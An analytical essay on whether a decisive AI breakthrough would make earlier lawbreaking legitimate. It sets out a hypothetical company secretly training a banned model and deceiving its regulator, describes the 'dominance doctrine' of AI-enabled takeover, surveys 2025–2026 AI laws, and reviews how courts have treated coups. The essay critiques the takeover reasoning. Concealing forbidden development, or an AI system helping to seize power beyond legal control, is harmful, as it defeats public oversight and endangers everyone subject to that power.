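# Whether a decisive AI breakthrough would make earlier lawbreaking legitimate

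## What would it mean for success to excuse a broken rule?

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some lawmakers want to ban certain systems altogether. These rules depend on someone being able to enforce them after a breach. If an AI system could make its owner stronger than the courts and governments behind the rules, the owner might expect to escape the consequences of breaking them. Judges have faced an older version of this problem when deciding what to do about people who took power illegally and kept it.

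Suppose a country forbids anyone to train an AI model above a certain level of capability, and a company there trains one anyway. It rents computing power through subsidiaries, tells the regulator the machines are running its existing products, and confines the project to a few dozen employees. The directors know they risk long prison terms, but they expect the model to give the company a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. They reason that no court will punish the winner. A government that had signed a treaty against such models could reason the same way about its treaty partners.

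The company is invented, but people do hold the belief about winning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, calls it the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good the best systems are, so whoever has them pulls further ahead and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader then uses the same systems for military ends, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate. Eventually it can neutralise every opponent with little loss to itself and shut down all other AI programmes. President Trump put the idea more briefly to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Superintelligence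 usually means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Experts dispute whether anyone could reach such a position. Amadori and colleagues describe two rival camps, one expecting humans to lose control of a system that powerful and the other expecting AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power.

### The argument in premises

The directors' reasoning contains more steps than "no court will punish the winner" suggests. Written out, it runs roughly as follows.

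1. A sufficiently advanced AI model would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The company can finish such a model, and keep control of it, before anyone discovers the project and stops it.
3. When people break the law to gain power and then hold on to it, courts and governments accept the result.
4. Courts and governments would treat a company that won by means of AI in the same way.
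5. Their acceptance would cover the original offence as well as its result, and it would last.
6. If the project fails, the penalties are small beside what the company stood to gain.
7. Therefore the prohibition gives the company no good reason to hold back.

The conclusion is only about prudence. The directors may want to make the stronger claim that a victory would show they had been entitled to break the rule, but premises 1 to 6 don't support it. They would need to add the premise that winning, or other people's acceptance of the win, confers a right.

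Premise 1 is also in tension with the three premises about acceptance. If the company's lead were so great that nobody could enforce anything against it, it would not need a friendly court, and premises 3 to 5 would be unnecessary. If it still needed banks, suppliers, employees and a functioning legal system, it would need acceptance, but the people it depended on would have some choice about whether to give it and on what terms. The directors tend to imagine the first situation when they think about their strength and the second when they think about enjoying the proceeds.

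### Four outcomes

"Acceptance" can mean several things. Lawyers speak of ratification, which here covers any later act of a court, legislature, executive or foreign state that accepts illegal conduct, its result, or the lawbreaker's freedom from punishment. An act may accept one of these without accepting the others.

A company builds a toll bridge without the legally required permit. By the time the authorities act, half the town is driving over it to work. The bridge is now a fait accompli, a change made before others could stop it, which they must either accept or reverse with difficulty.

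The legislature might pass a statute that counts the permit as granted the day before construction began. This is retroactive validation, the strongest form of ratification, because it treats the act as lawful from the moment the company did it. Any fine the company has paid loses its legal basis. If an engineer resigned because the site was illegal, the law now treats the site as having been legal at the time.

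A judge might instead accept the result while still treating the building work as unlawful. She would refuse to order demolition and would enforce the company's toll contracts because the town now depends on the crossing, but a prosecutor could still charge the director who built the bridge. Under the related necessity doctrine, courts may uphold particular acts of an unlawful government because ordinary life or public order requires it.

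The governor might instead pardon the director. That would give him immunity, meaning protection from prosecution or suit, so his act would go unpunished but would still be unlawful. The pardon wouldn't protect the bridge, which a court could order torn down the following week.

In the last version, the company posts armed guards at both ends and the county's only sheriff resigns. The director again goes unpunished, this time because nobody is left who can enforce the rule. This is incapacity, and no official has forgiven or accepted anything. The act is still an offence, and a new sheriff with enough deputies could begin the case.

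So whether the director keeps his bridge is a separate question from whether he goes to prison. Similarly, a government might decide that the AI company's forbidden model is too useful to destroy, put it to work under new management, and prosecute the people who trained it. Premise 5 treats the two questions as one, but evidence that courts accept the results of lawbreaking does not show that they spare the offenders. A state's incapacity to punish offenders would spare them, but only while the imbalance of force lasted.

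### Validity, effectiveness and legitimacy

Officers who arrest their president and begin to rule by decree commit usurpation, which is the taking of governmental power in breach of the constitution in force. If a week later the ministries are following their orders, taxes are coming in, and no other group is running a competing government, the new regime also has effectiveness, meaning that people generally obey it and it has no rival. Effectiveness is a matter of fact, so a foreign journalist could report on it without taking a view of the law.

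Whether a decree of the new regime is law is a separate matter. If a landlord relies on the decree to evict a tenant, and the tenant objects that the officers had no power to issue it, a judge must decide whether it is valid. The decree is valid if courts and officials apply it as law. A valid rule may still be unjust, and people may often break it, as drivers do with speed limits on empty motorways.

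Legitimacy is the moral or political right to rule or to act. Citizens may deny that the officers have this right even after every court in the country enforces the officers' decrees. They would not be making a legal mistake, because their claim is moral or political.

The directors' argument slips from one of these three to the next. It starts with control ("we shall be the strongest party"), moves to law ("the courts will go along with it") and usually ends in morals ("so it will have been all right"). Lawyers have long argued over whether effectiveness can produce validity. Getting from validity to legitimacy takes a moral argument, which no court can supply by ruling on the law. The first term also fits a company awkwardly, since everyone may depend on a firm's product without the firm governing anybody.

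### The rules a developer could break in December 2026

The total prohibition in the directors' case resembles some current proposals, but the AI rules that bind developers today in the European Union and California regulate development without forbidding it.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Providers can also be fined for withholding documents from the Commission or denying it access to a model, according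 to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law, whose full text is in the policy database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General may sue for it. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to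 the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the penalties in that bill were tied to the cost of computing power, at up to 10% of it for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million.

If the secret project took place in California now, the training itself would not violate SB 53. The law requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company does not trigger the duty. The company would more likely violate the law by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to submit a required summary, or departing from its own published framework. Its employees might also report it, since SB 53 protects those who work on these risks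 from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger.

New York's RAISE Act comes somewhat closer to a bar on development, but as of December 2026 it is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement covers such things as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. A developer who fails to file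 faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus whatever it owes towards the cost of running the scheme, under the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

The federal measures of 2026 are a patchwork. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access for everyone. That order was binding, but it came after release and restricted who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could train them. At the end of June, Forrest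 concluded that there was "no overarching set of federal regulations".

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act state that their duties add to those under other laws. A secret project that deceived investors or stole a competitor's work could therefore bring charges of fraud or theft, to which the AI statutes' million-dollar caps would not apply. Premise 6 looks much weaker when these other penalties are counted.

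Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). California's SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so ordinary legislation could end a developer's duties under it. That would change what the developer has to do in future, but it would not forgive what the developer did before.

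The proposal nearest to the directors' case is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, before it had a number. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The more firmly the directors believe premise 1, the harder it is for them to deny that they are building a system that fits the second definition.

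A national ban would not apply to developers abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The prohibition would begin at a hundredth of the scale at which California's law begins to require paperwork, and it would have prohibited the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit. To make secret projects harder, the coalition would also ban large concentrations of AI chips outside monitored facilities. The limit would be the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions for states reluctant to join. They concede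 that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

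## How have courts treated people who seized power and kept it?

The directors' third premise was that courts and governments accept the result when people break the law to gain power and then keep it. Much of the evidence about courts comes from former British colonies. Their judges share the common law, which courts build up case by case, and they read one another's judgments. After a coup, they usually had to decide whether the new rulers' decrees were law in order to settle a narrower dispute, such as a prisoner's request for release or a taxpayer's challenge to a bill. The law professor Tayyab Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, collected thirteen such cases from 1958 to 1989.

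### Pakistan and Uganda: control is enough

On 7 October 1958 Pakistan's President, Iskandar Mirza, abolished the constitution, dissolved the national and provincial assemblies, and put the head of the army in charge of martial law. An election due in February had threatened to remove the ruling group from power. Mirza then ordered that existing laws would remain in force unless the new regime changed them.

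*State v Dosso* began as four criminal appeals. The year before the coup, two High Courts had struck down proceedings under a colonial regulation for the tribal areas because the regulation violated the constitution's guarantees of due process and equal protection. About 20 days after the coup, the Supreme Court held that, with the constitution gone, those rulings no longer protected the accused.

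In *Dosso*, Pakistan's Supreme Court made a revolution's legality depend on its success. If a revolution fails, the Court reasoned, its organisers are traitors under the old constitution. If they can make the inhabitants conform, the revolution itself becomes a source of law, and nobody can judge it by the constitution it destroyed. The Chief Justice took this from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, whose theory several later judgments also cite. He pointed to no evidence that Pakistanis were obeying the new regime, and after 20 days there could not have been much. When the Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in 1972, it called the finding premature, because the regime that was "effective" one day had fallen the next. According to Mahmud, the later judges also noted that the judge who wrote the main opinion in *Dosso* had been involved in drafting the martial law order at issue.

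Uganda's High Court followed *Dosso* but at least asked for proof. In February 1966 Prime Minister Milton Obote, facing calls for a corruption investigation, took full power with the army's support and abolished the 1962 constitution. In April he reconvened the National Assembly to approve a new one. That August the government served a detention order on Michael Matovu, a county chief, who applied for release, arguing that the order violated his rights under the old constitution.

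The government's lawyers said the judges could not examine the new constitution because they had sworn an oath to it and because making a constitution is a political act. The judges rejected both arguments and held that their oath to uphold the constitution obliged them to find out whether there was a valid one. They then set four requirements: there must have been an abrupt political change, the existing constitution must not have provided for it, the change must have destroyed the old legal order apart from what the new rulers preserved, and the new constitution and government must be effective.

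The first three requirements do little more than describe a coup, so the decision depended on the fourth. The judges had many sworn statements from officials that the people had accepted the new constitution, and nobody filed contrary evidence. They also noted that every foreign country Uganda dealt with had recognised the government. More than five months after the seizure, they upheld the new constitution and dismissed Matovu's application. But the officials who swore to the government's effectiveness worked for that government. Mahmud found the same weakness in case after case, with courts relying on self-serving statements from people under the usurpers' control or on facts that the judges declared too well known to need proof.

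### Rhodesia: a usurper with a rival

Southern Rhodesia was a self-governing British colony under a white minority government. Its 1961 constitution envisaged gradual progress towards majority rule. On 11 November 1965 the colony's ministers declared independence and adopted a constitution that dropped this aim. The British Governor dismissed them, but told judges and civil servants to carry on with their normal tasks. A week later Britain declared the new constitution void. The ministers went on governing regardless.

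Daniel Madzimbamuto was already in detention under an emergency order made lawfully a few days before the declaration. The emergency ran out on 4 February 1966, and the new regime renewed it. His wife argued that the regime had no power to do so.

Two High Court judges gave the first ruling on 9 September 1966, ten months after the declaration. They held that both the constitution and the government were unlawful, but left Madzimbamuto in prison. They said that the regime was the only effective government in the country, and that refusing to apply its emergency measures would create chaos and a legal vacuum.

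The appeal judges ruled on 29 January 1968, more than two years into the rebellion, and split three ways. Chief Justice Beadle and one colleague held that the regime was in control and seemed likely to stay there. Beadle could not yet call this certain because Britain was still trying to end the rebellion, so he allowed the regime only the powers its lawful predecessor had held. Two other judges thought it was already the lawful government for internal purposes. The fifth, Justice Fieldsend, held that a court could not declare the constitution that created it no longer in force. He would have upheld only measures needed for the ordinary running of the country that did not defeat citizens' rights or entrench the usurpers. The Court found the regulation used to detain Madzimbamuto invalid, but the minister immediately detained him again under a different one.

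His wife then appealed to the Privy Council in London, the colony's final court of appeal. The regime said it would not enforce an adverse decision, and later in 1968 the Privy Council ruled against it. The majority held that a usurper could not be a lawful government for any purpose while the lawful sovereign was still taking steps to regain control. That distinguished Rhodesia from Pakistan and Uganda, where no rival remained. The majority also refused to uphold the detention on grounds of necessity, since no local need could override an Act of the British Parliament.

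In *R v Ndhlovu*, also in 1968, the Rhodesian court declined to follow the Privy Council's ruling. Beadle was now reasonably certain that Britain would not unseat the regime, and the court held that the regime was lawful and its constitution the only valid one. The judges also had a practical reason for the change. According to a note in the report of the Privy Council case, they thought the London decision had made it impossible to keep sitting under the 1961 constitution without acquiescing in breaches of British law, so they could carry on only as judges of the new order. Fieldsend had resigned in March, and Justice Young resigned in August.

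### What necessity allows

The first Rhodesian judges relied on the necessity doctrine to uphold the emergency measures. The doctrine had earlier been used to protect lawful governments in an emergency. In 1964 the Supreme Court of Cyprus set four conditions for applying it: the emergency must be real and unavoidable, there must be no other remedy, the measure must be in proportion to the need, and it must last no longer than the emergency.

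One objection to extending the doctrine of necessity to usurpers is that they caused the emergency themselves, and Beadle declined to use the doctrine partly for that reason. But voiding every act of the regime would hurt people who had usually done nothing wrong. Couples who had married under it might not be married, and sellers might not be able to enforce their contracts. In 1988, Lesotho's Chief Justice focused on the necessity facing the court. He said a judge could uphold an act to preserve the fabric of society, but could not use necessity to make the regime itself lawful.

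Even so, courts can use the doctrine of necessity to uphold many of a usurper's acts. Lord Pearce, dissenting in the Privy Council, would have upheld acts reasonably required for the orderly running of the state if they did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution or directly help the usurpation. He thought detention without trial could pass this test. Pakistan's Supreme Court went much further in 1977, when it used necessity to uphold a military takeover and let the generals amend the constitution.

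### Grenada: obedience from fear does not count

In March 1979 a left-wing party, the New Jewel Movement, overthrew Grenada's Prime Minister, suspended the constitution and set up its own courts. Its government lasted until October 1983, when a split within it led to the killing of its Prime Minister and several other ministers. A military council took over, and six days later the United States and some Caribbean states invaded. Grenada later held elections and restored the old constitution, but it kept the revolutionary courts.

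In *Mitchell v DPP*, 19 leaders of the military council faced trial for murder in one of those courts. They objected that the court was unconstitutional, since the revolutionaries had created it by decree. The Court of Appeal decided the point in 1986, about seven years after the coup and more than two years after the regime had fallen. Its President, Justice Haynes, set four conditions for a revolutionary government to become lawful:

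1. The revolution had succeeded, leaving the government firmly established and without a rival.
2. Its rule was effective, in that people generally obeyed it.
3. They obeyed because they accepted and supported it, and did not merely submit out of fear.
4. The regime did not appear oppressive and undemocratic.

The first two were familiar from earlier cases. Haynes added the others because he did not want the courts to encourage power-seeking politicians or "over-ambitious army officers" to think that a few years in control would make them a lawful government. To avoid that, he was willing to leave a government in effective control without legal standing.

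He found that Grenada's revolutionaries had met the first two conditions, but he had too little evidence of popular support. He asked why the leaders of a popular revolution would have delayed so long in seeking a mandate. Justice Liverpool considered much the same history and concluded that the government had become lawful, because people obeyed it and paid their taxes without resistance, and many countries recognised it. Whether a government meets the third condition, popular support, therefore depends heavily on what a judge will accept as proof. People can vote against a government at little risk, but they may pay taxes only because they fear punishment. Lesotho's Chief Justice dropped the last two conditions, reasoning that a court must give effect to people's decision to accept a government even if they made it out of weakness or fear.

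Haynes had the advantage of ruling when the regime could no longer retaliate, and neither side had asked him to decide whether the regime had been lawful. His strictness did not help the accused. All three judges upheld the trial court temporarily, on grounds of necessity, so a court the revolutionaries had created could try the men who took power after them.

### Fiji: two refusals and a qualified acceptance

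Fiji's courts have repeatedly had to deal with seizures of power, and the Supreme Court of Fiji (2025) recounted the history in an advisory opinion. On 19 May 2000, gunmen led by George Speight seized the parliament building and took Prime Minister Mahendra Chaudhry and most of his cabinet hostage. Ten days later the head of the armed forces, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, declared the 1997 constitution abolished and took power. The gunmen released the hostages in July, but an interim government took office and Chaudhry did not return as prime minister.

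A citizen named Chandrika Prasad challenged the abolition and won. The interim government appealed, in effect asking the judges to declare it lawful about seven months after its creation. On 1 March 2001, nine months after the abolition, the Court of Appeal refused. It put the burden of proof on the regime and set a high standard. The regime had to show that it controlled the country, had no rival, and was obeyed because people accepted it. Elections would be powerful evidence, and a longer time in power would strengthen its case. The judges gave little weight to the normal running of tax offices and land registries, since a coup leaves most such work unchanged. They also counted Chaudhry's elected government as a rival because it was willing to resume office, even though it had no soldiers.

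In the same judgment the Court of Appeal held that necessity could not justify abolishing the constitution. It said Bainimarama could have taken any steps needed to free the hostages and restore order, even ones the constitution did not provide for, so long as he returned to it afterwards.

The government only partly complied with the court's ruling. The constitution stayed in force, but the President did not recall Parliament or reinstate Chaudhry, whose government the coup had removed. Instead, the President appointed Laisenia Qarase as interim Prime Minister and called an election, which Qarase's party won.

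Bainimarama staged another coup on 5 December 2006, against Qarase. For more than two years the new rulers claimed to be acting within the 1997 constitution. On 9 April 2009, in *Qarase v Bainimarama*, the Court of Appeal held that they were not. It rejected their arguments based on necessity and on special powers of the President. It held that the President could remedy the breach by appointing a caretaker Prime Minister who would advise calling an election. The next day the President issued decrees that abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges. Within a week, a further decree restored a court system.

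In 2012 the regime appointed a commission to draft a new constitution, then rejected the commission's draft and imposed its own by decree in September 2013. Bainimarama won elections under it in 2014 and 2018. He narrowly lost in 2022 and peacefully handed over power to Sitiveni Rabuka, who had led two coups in 1987. After Rabuka's government failed to get a constitutional amendment through Parliament in March 2025, it asked the judges whether the 1997 constitution was still in force and, if not, how the 2013 one could be changed.

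The Supreme Court of Fiji answered on 29 August 2025, almost 19 years after the coup. It said that judges weighing a constitution imposed after a coup should consider:

- how well government works under it, and whether people obey the laws made under it;
- how long it has lasted;
- whether there have been popular elections;
- how far people have arranged their affairs in reliance on it;
- what disorder might follow if the court refused to recognise it.

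The judges treated broad acceptance, or at least acquiescence, as a key factor. They also considered whether the constitution lived up to its own democratic values, how well it protected basic rights, and whether the people could amend it. They warned that "too low a threshold" could expose the rule of law to repeated attacks on lawful governments, and said they would not adopt the threshold in *Dosso*.

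The 2013 constitution met these criteria. Parliament had enacted more than 400 statutes under it. The judges doubted that Bainimarama had enough popular support in the years just after 2009, given evidence of thuggish behaviour towards opponents and limits on the press, but they thought the 2014 election settled the matter. Turnout was 84.6%, and his party took 59% of the vote against 28% for a party that promised to bring back the 1997 constitution. Years of such restrictions may have limited how freely voters could choose, though international observers called the election credible.

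The judges recognised the new constitution, but they said explicitly that abolishing the old one had been unlawful and that their recognition did not change this.

The judges also did not accept the whole of the 2013 constitution. It required three-quarters of Parliament, then three-quarters of voters in a referendum, to approve any amendment, and it forbade any change to the amendment rules themselves. The judges thought the referendum requirement probably meant three-quarters of all registered voters. Turnout in the 2018 and 2022 elections was 71.9% and 68.3%, so even a unanimous vote would have failed at those levels. The judges refused to recognise the ban on changing the amendment rules. They cut the parliamentary majority to two-thirds, or 37 of the 55 members instead of 42, and the referendum requirement to a simple majority of those voting.

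The coup-makers did better on immunity. Since 1990 Fiji's constitutions have protected participants in the 1987 coups from prosecution and suit. A 2010 decree extended immunity to the events of 2000 to 2009, but excluded members of the security forces who had joined in the seizure of Parliament or a later mutiny. The 2013 constitution confirmed these immunities, added more and forbade any amendment to them. The Supreme Court of Fiji acknowledged that such clauses might encourage coups by leading plotters to expect the same treatment, but left them in place. The judges thought the immunities had probably been a condition of the peaceful return to democracy, and noted that Fiji had had such immunities for 35 years.

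This is much closer to what the directors hope for than *Mitchell* was, since the result stands and the people who brought it about go free. But their immunity came from decrees and constitutions written by or for them, and the judges only declined to take it away.

### Seven out of eight

Mahmud concluded that, with one exception, courts had validated every usurping regime that was still in power when they ruled. Across his thirteen cases, the outcome depended heavily on whether the regime still held power.

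| Case | Usurper at the time of judgment | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Dosso*, Pakistan 1958 | In power | Regime lawful |
| *Matovu*, Uganda 1966 | In power | Regime lawful |
| *Madzimbamuto*, Rhodesia 1968 | In power | Local judges upheld its acts and later its legality; the Privy Council refused |
| *Sallah*, Ghana 1970 | Gone | Coup not treated as creating a new legal order |
| *Lakanmi*, Nigeria 1970 | In power | Decrees struck down |
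| *Jilani*, Pakistan 1972 | Gone | Usurpation illegal, though some acts stood |
| *Liasi*, Cyprus 1975 | Gone after eight days | Regime unlawful |
| *Bhutto*, Pakistan 1977 | In power | Takeover upheld as necessary |
| *Valabhaji*, Seychelles 1981 | In power | Regime lawful |
| *Mitchell*, Grenada 1986 | Gone | Regime not shown to be lawful; its court upheld as necessary |
| *Mokotso*, Lesotho 1988 | In power | Regime lawful |
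| *Matanzima*, Transkei 1988 | In power | Regime lawful |
| *Banda*, Bophuthatswana 1989 | Coup had failed | Plotters could stand trial for treason |

In eight of the thirteen cases, the usurper still held power, and local courts validated the usurper's government in seven of them. In the other five cases, no final ruling declared the government lawful. The judges used various tests, but whether the usurper was still in office predicts the outcome better than any of them.

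Nigeria's Supreme Court was the exception. On 24 April 1970 it held that the military government was only an interim one, bound by what remained of the constitution, and struck down decrees that seized the assets of named people. On 9 May the government issued a decree declaring that the events of 1966 had been revolutions and that the judgment was void. The Court later gave way. Since Mahmud wrote, Fiji's courts have also refused to validate seizures of power, in 2001 and 2009, with very different consequences for the judges.

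Usurpers have a say in who sits as a judge, so the sample is not a fair cross-section and the figure of seven out of eight may be unreliable. In Pakistan in 1977, the regime removed the Chief Justice within two days of the Court agreeing to hear the challenge to the coup. His successor wrote the main judgment upholding the coup. In 1981 the regime demanded a new oath and invited only selected judges to take it. Nineteen lost their posts, including that successor, who refused the oath. Fiji's Supreme Court judges left office after the second coup of 1987 because they would not transfer their allegiance. In Rhodesia, the judge who had most firmly denied the regime's legality was among those who resigned.

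The table is also selective, because it includes only disputes that reached judgment and so omits usurpers whom nobody dared to sue. Mahmud cites a count of 232 coups worldwide between 1945 and 1978, but only eight of his cases date from those years. His survey leaves out civil-law countries, including most of Latin America, where regimes that seized power did not regard their validity as a matter for judges. Even in common-law countries, a court may avoid ruling on a regime's validity, as Rhodesia's did for some time.

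Because of these biases, seven out of eight overstates how persuasive independent judges find success, though it may understate how safe a usurper in firm control is from the local courts. That safety helps the directors less than it seems to. If judges accept a regime because it can replace them, their acceptance depends on its strength, and the regime could not rely on it for protection if that strength failed.

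The figure also doesn't measure the odds for someone deciding whether to break the law, because it covers only people who seized power and still held it at judgment. In 1988, soldiers seized the government of Bophuthatswana, a territory that South Africa had declared independent under apartheid. South African forces put the coup down, and 195 people went on trial for treason. Before the attempt, the soldiers could not have known which row of the table they would end up in.

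### What else could a judge do?

Mahmud thought validation was a mistake and compared it with three alternatives. One is for the court to apply the old constitution strictly and declare the regime unlawful. This is consistent and might deter later coups, but Nigeria's experience suggests that the regime will override the ruling. Another is for the judges to resign. This denies the regime their approval, but it ends their careers and lets the regime fill the bench with supporters.

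He preferred that courts refuse to decide. On this view, whether a regime deserves to rule is a political and moral question, and whether its success has created a new legal order is a question for legal theory. A court should declare both outside its competence but continue to review how the regime uses its powers. He drew on *Luther v Borden* (1849), in which the United States Supreme Court declined to choose between rival governments of Rhode Island after a rebellion. The judges would avoid an open confrontation, and the usurpers would not get a judgment they could cite against their opponents.

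A court cannot easily stay neutral while it keeps working. If it sends someone to prison under a decree, it has treated the decree as law, whatever it says about the person who issued it. The American Chief Justice made a similar point in *Luther* itself, saying that a court that decides anything affirms the government under which it sits. Uganda's judges considered and rejected the political-question argument, and Lesotho's Chief Justice insisted that a judge had to decide. Refusing to rule on a regime's legitimacy may still be the least bad choice for a court under threat, since it keeps experienced judges in place to protect people from particular abuses.

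Usurpers also have a reason to bargain with courts. Mahmud observed that they often let courts examine their legality, even after issuing decrees forbidding it, because a favourable ruling helps them to be accepted. One of the Rhodesian judges remarked that the government's status was in doubt only because the High Court's attitude was uncertain. A court whose ruling matters this much might be able to ask for something in return for a favourable one.

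The Supreme Court of Fiji came close to doing this in 2025. Several lawyers argued that it had to recognise the 2013 constitution as a whole or not at all, but it recognised the constitution with conditions. The court was in an unusually comfortable position because Bainimarama had been out of office for more than two years and the government that asked for the opinion wanted the amendment rules loosened. The judges who ruled against him in 2009, while he still commanded the army, lost their jobs the next day.

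## Does acceptance clear the original act, and does it last?

The directors' fifth premise was that acceptance would cover the original offence as well as its result, and would last. The judges in the last section said little about the offence. Most were settling disputes over detention, tax or a new constitution, often when nobody could have put the new rulers on trial. A few judges held that a successful regime's laws had been valid from its first day in power, and their rulings are the best support the directors have.

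### Valid from the first day

On 5 June 1977, a year after independence, a coup removed the government of Seychelles. Its leaders made the former Prime Minister, France-Albert René, President and gave him power to legislate by decree. On 28 June they revoked the constitution. After the tax office raised his assessments under a 1978 decree, a taxpayer argued that every law René had made alone was void.

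The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1981, in *Valabhaji v Controller of Taxes*. According to Mahmud, two of the three judges held that legitimacy applies retroactively. The court's President, Sir Michael Hogan, said that once a regime is firmly established, its legitimacy extends to the laws it made from the start of its control. Justice Mustafa thought a court could not divide such a government into legitimate and illegitimate parts.

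The point was narrow. The case was about tax, and nobody asked whether René's supporters had committed treason. The court may not have needed to backdate the regime's legality to decide it. Hogan believed that the regime had won general acceptance by 28 June 1977, which would have made it lawful before it issued the 1978 decree. On that finding, only the laws from the first three weeks needed to be validated retroactively.

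Hogan relied on an American case about an unpaid bill. In March 1861 Pennsylvania merchants sold goods to George Bruffy of Virginia. The Civil War began the next month. In August the Confederacy, the breakaway government Virginia had joined, passed a law seizing debts owed to northerners. Bruffy paid the Confederate receiver and later died. The merchants sued his estate, and its administrator replied that Bruffy had already paid.

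In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Bruffy* (1878), Justice Field wrote that the validity of a breakaway government's acts depends "entirely upon its ultimate success". If it wins independence and recognition, courts uphold its acts from the beginning, as they had upheld the American states' confiscations during the war against Britain. If it fails, its acts lose their legal force. The Confederacy had failed, so an estate that had paid a debt to the Confederate government instead of the creditor had to pay it again, with interest.

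Field was therefore explaining why a loser's law was void. His remarks about winners, which concerned secession, were not needed to decide the case. He gave a looser rule for a government that takes over a whole state, as Cromwell's did in England. Under that rule, other nations treat the government as having rightful authority in most respects, and people keep most of the rights they acquired under it even after the old rulers return. René's government had taken over a whole state, so Hogan was applying a rule about secession to a coup.

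Field also quoted a former Chief Justice's remark that if rebels succeed, "the new government will justify its founders". This is a sound prediction about courts that the winners control, but once the winners are gone, it gives courts no reason to agree with them.

South African forces had put down the 1988 coup in the territory of Bophuthatswana, and judges there later had to rule on a takeover by South Africa itself. In March 1994 strikes and looting broke out in the territory, largely because President Lucas Mangope refused to let it rejoin South Africa or let its people vote in the coming election. South African troops arrived at his government's request. On 12 March, South Africa's foreign minister told Mangope that he could no longer head the government. Two administrators replaced him and suspended much of the constitution, including its bill of rights.

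Mangope sued, and lost 37 days after his removal. In *Mangope v. Van Der Walt and Another* (1994), Judge Comrie of the High Court of South Africa found that the takeover plainly violated the territory's constitution. But he still recognised the administrators as a lawful government, because they were firmly established, most people were complying, and the South African army supported them. He said that a successful usurper's laws are valid from the start, and that courts elsewhere had accepted that an unconstitutional seizure could itself be lawful or become lawful.

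That comes close to clearing the seizure as well as the laws, as *Dosso* had. But Mangope no longer wanted his office back, no prosecution depended on the answer, and the territory was due to be absorbed into South Africa nine days later. Comrie said that Mangope had, in effect, asked him who should preside over the territory's "imminent demise".

None of these three courts was trying a usurper. Backdating a regime's laws settles who owes tax and who owns what, and it mostly protects people who had to live under those laws. A prosecutor could accept all of those laws as valid and still charge the people who seized power.

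In 1975, after the fall of a regime that had lasted eight days, a court in Cyprus said that a coup becomes legal if it passes two tests. The people must accept the change, even if only tacitly, and the next lawful government must recognise the regime's acts. The second test makes a usurper's position look weaker still, because his legal standing depends on successors who may include people he imprisoned for years. The Cypriot legislature had already passed a law declaring that the coup had no legal basis. Its drafters cited similar measures in France after the Vichy regime and in Greece after the dictatorship of 1967 to 1974.

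### Nigeria: the judgment that lasted fifteen days

While a regime holds power, it can retroactively make its own earlier acts lawful. In January 1966 Nigerian officers attempted a coup in which the Prime Minister died, and the remaining ministers handed the government to the head of the army. A second coup followed in July. The Supreme Court at first avoided a confrontation by treating the military government as lawful in a case that December, without calling it the product of a revolution.

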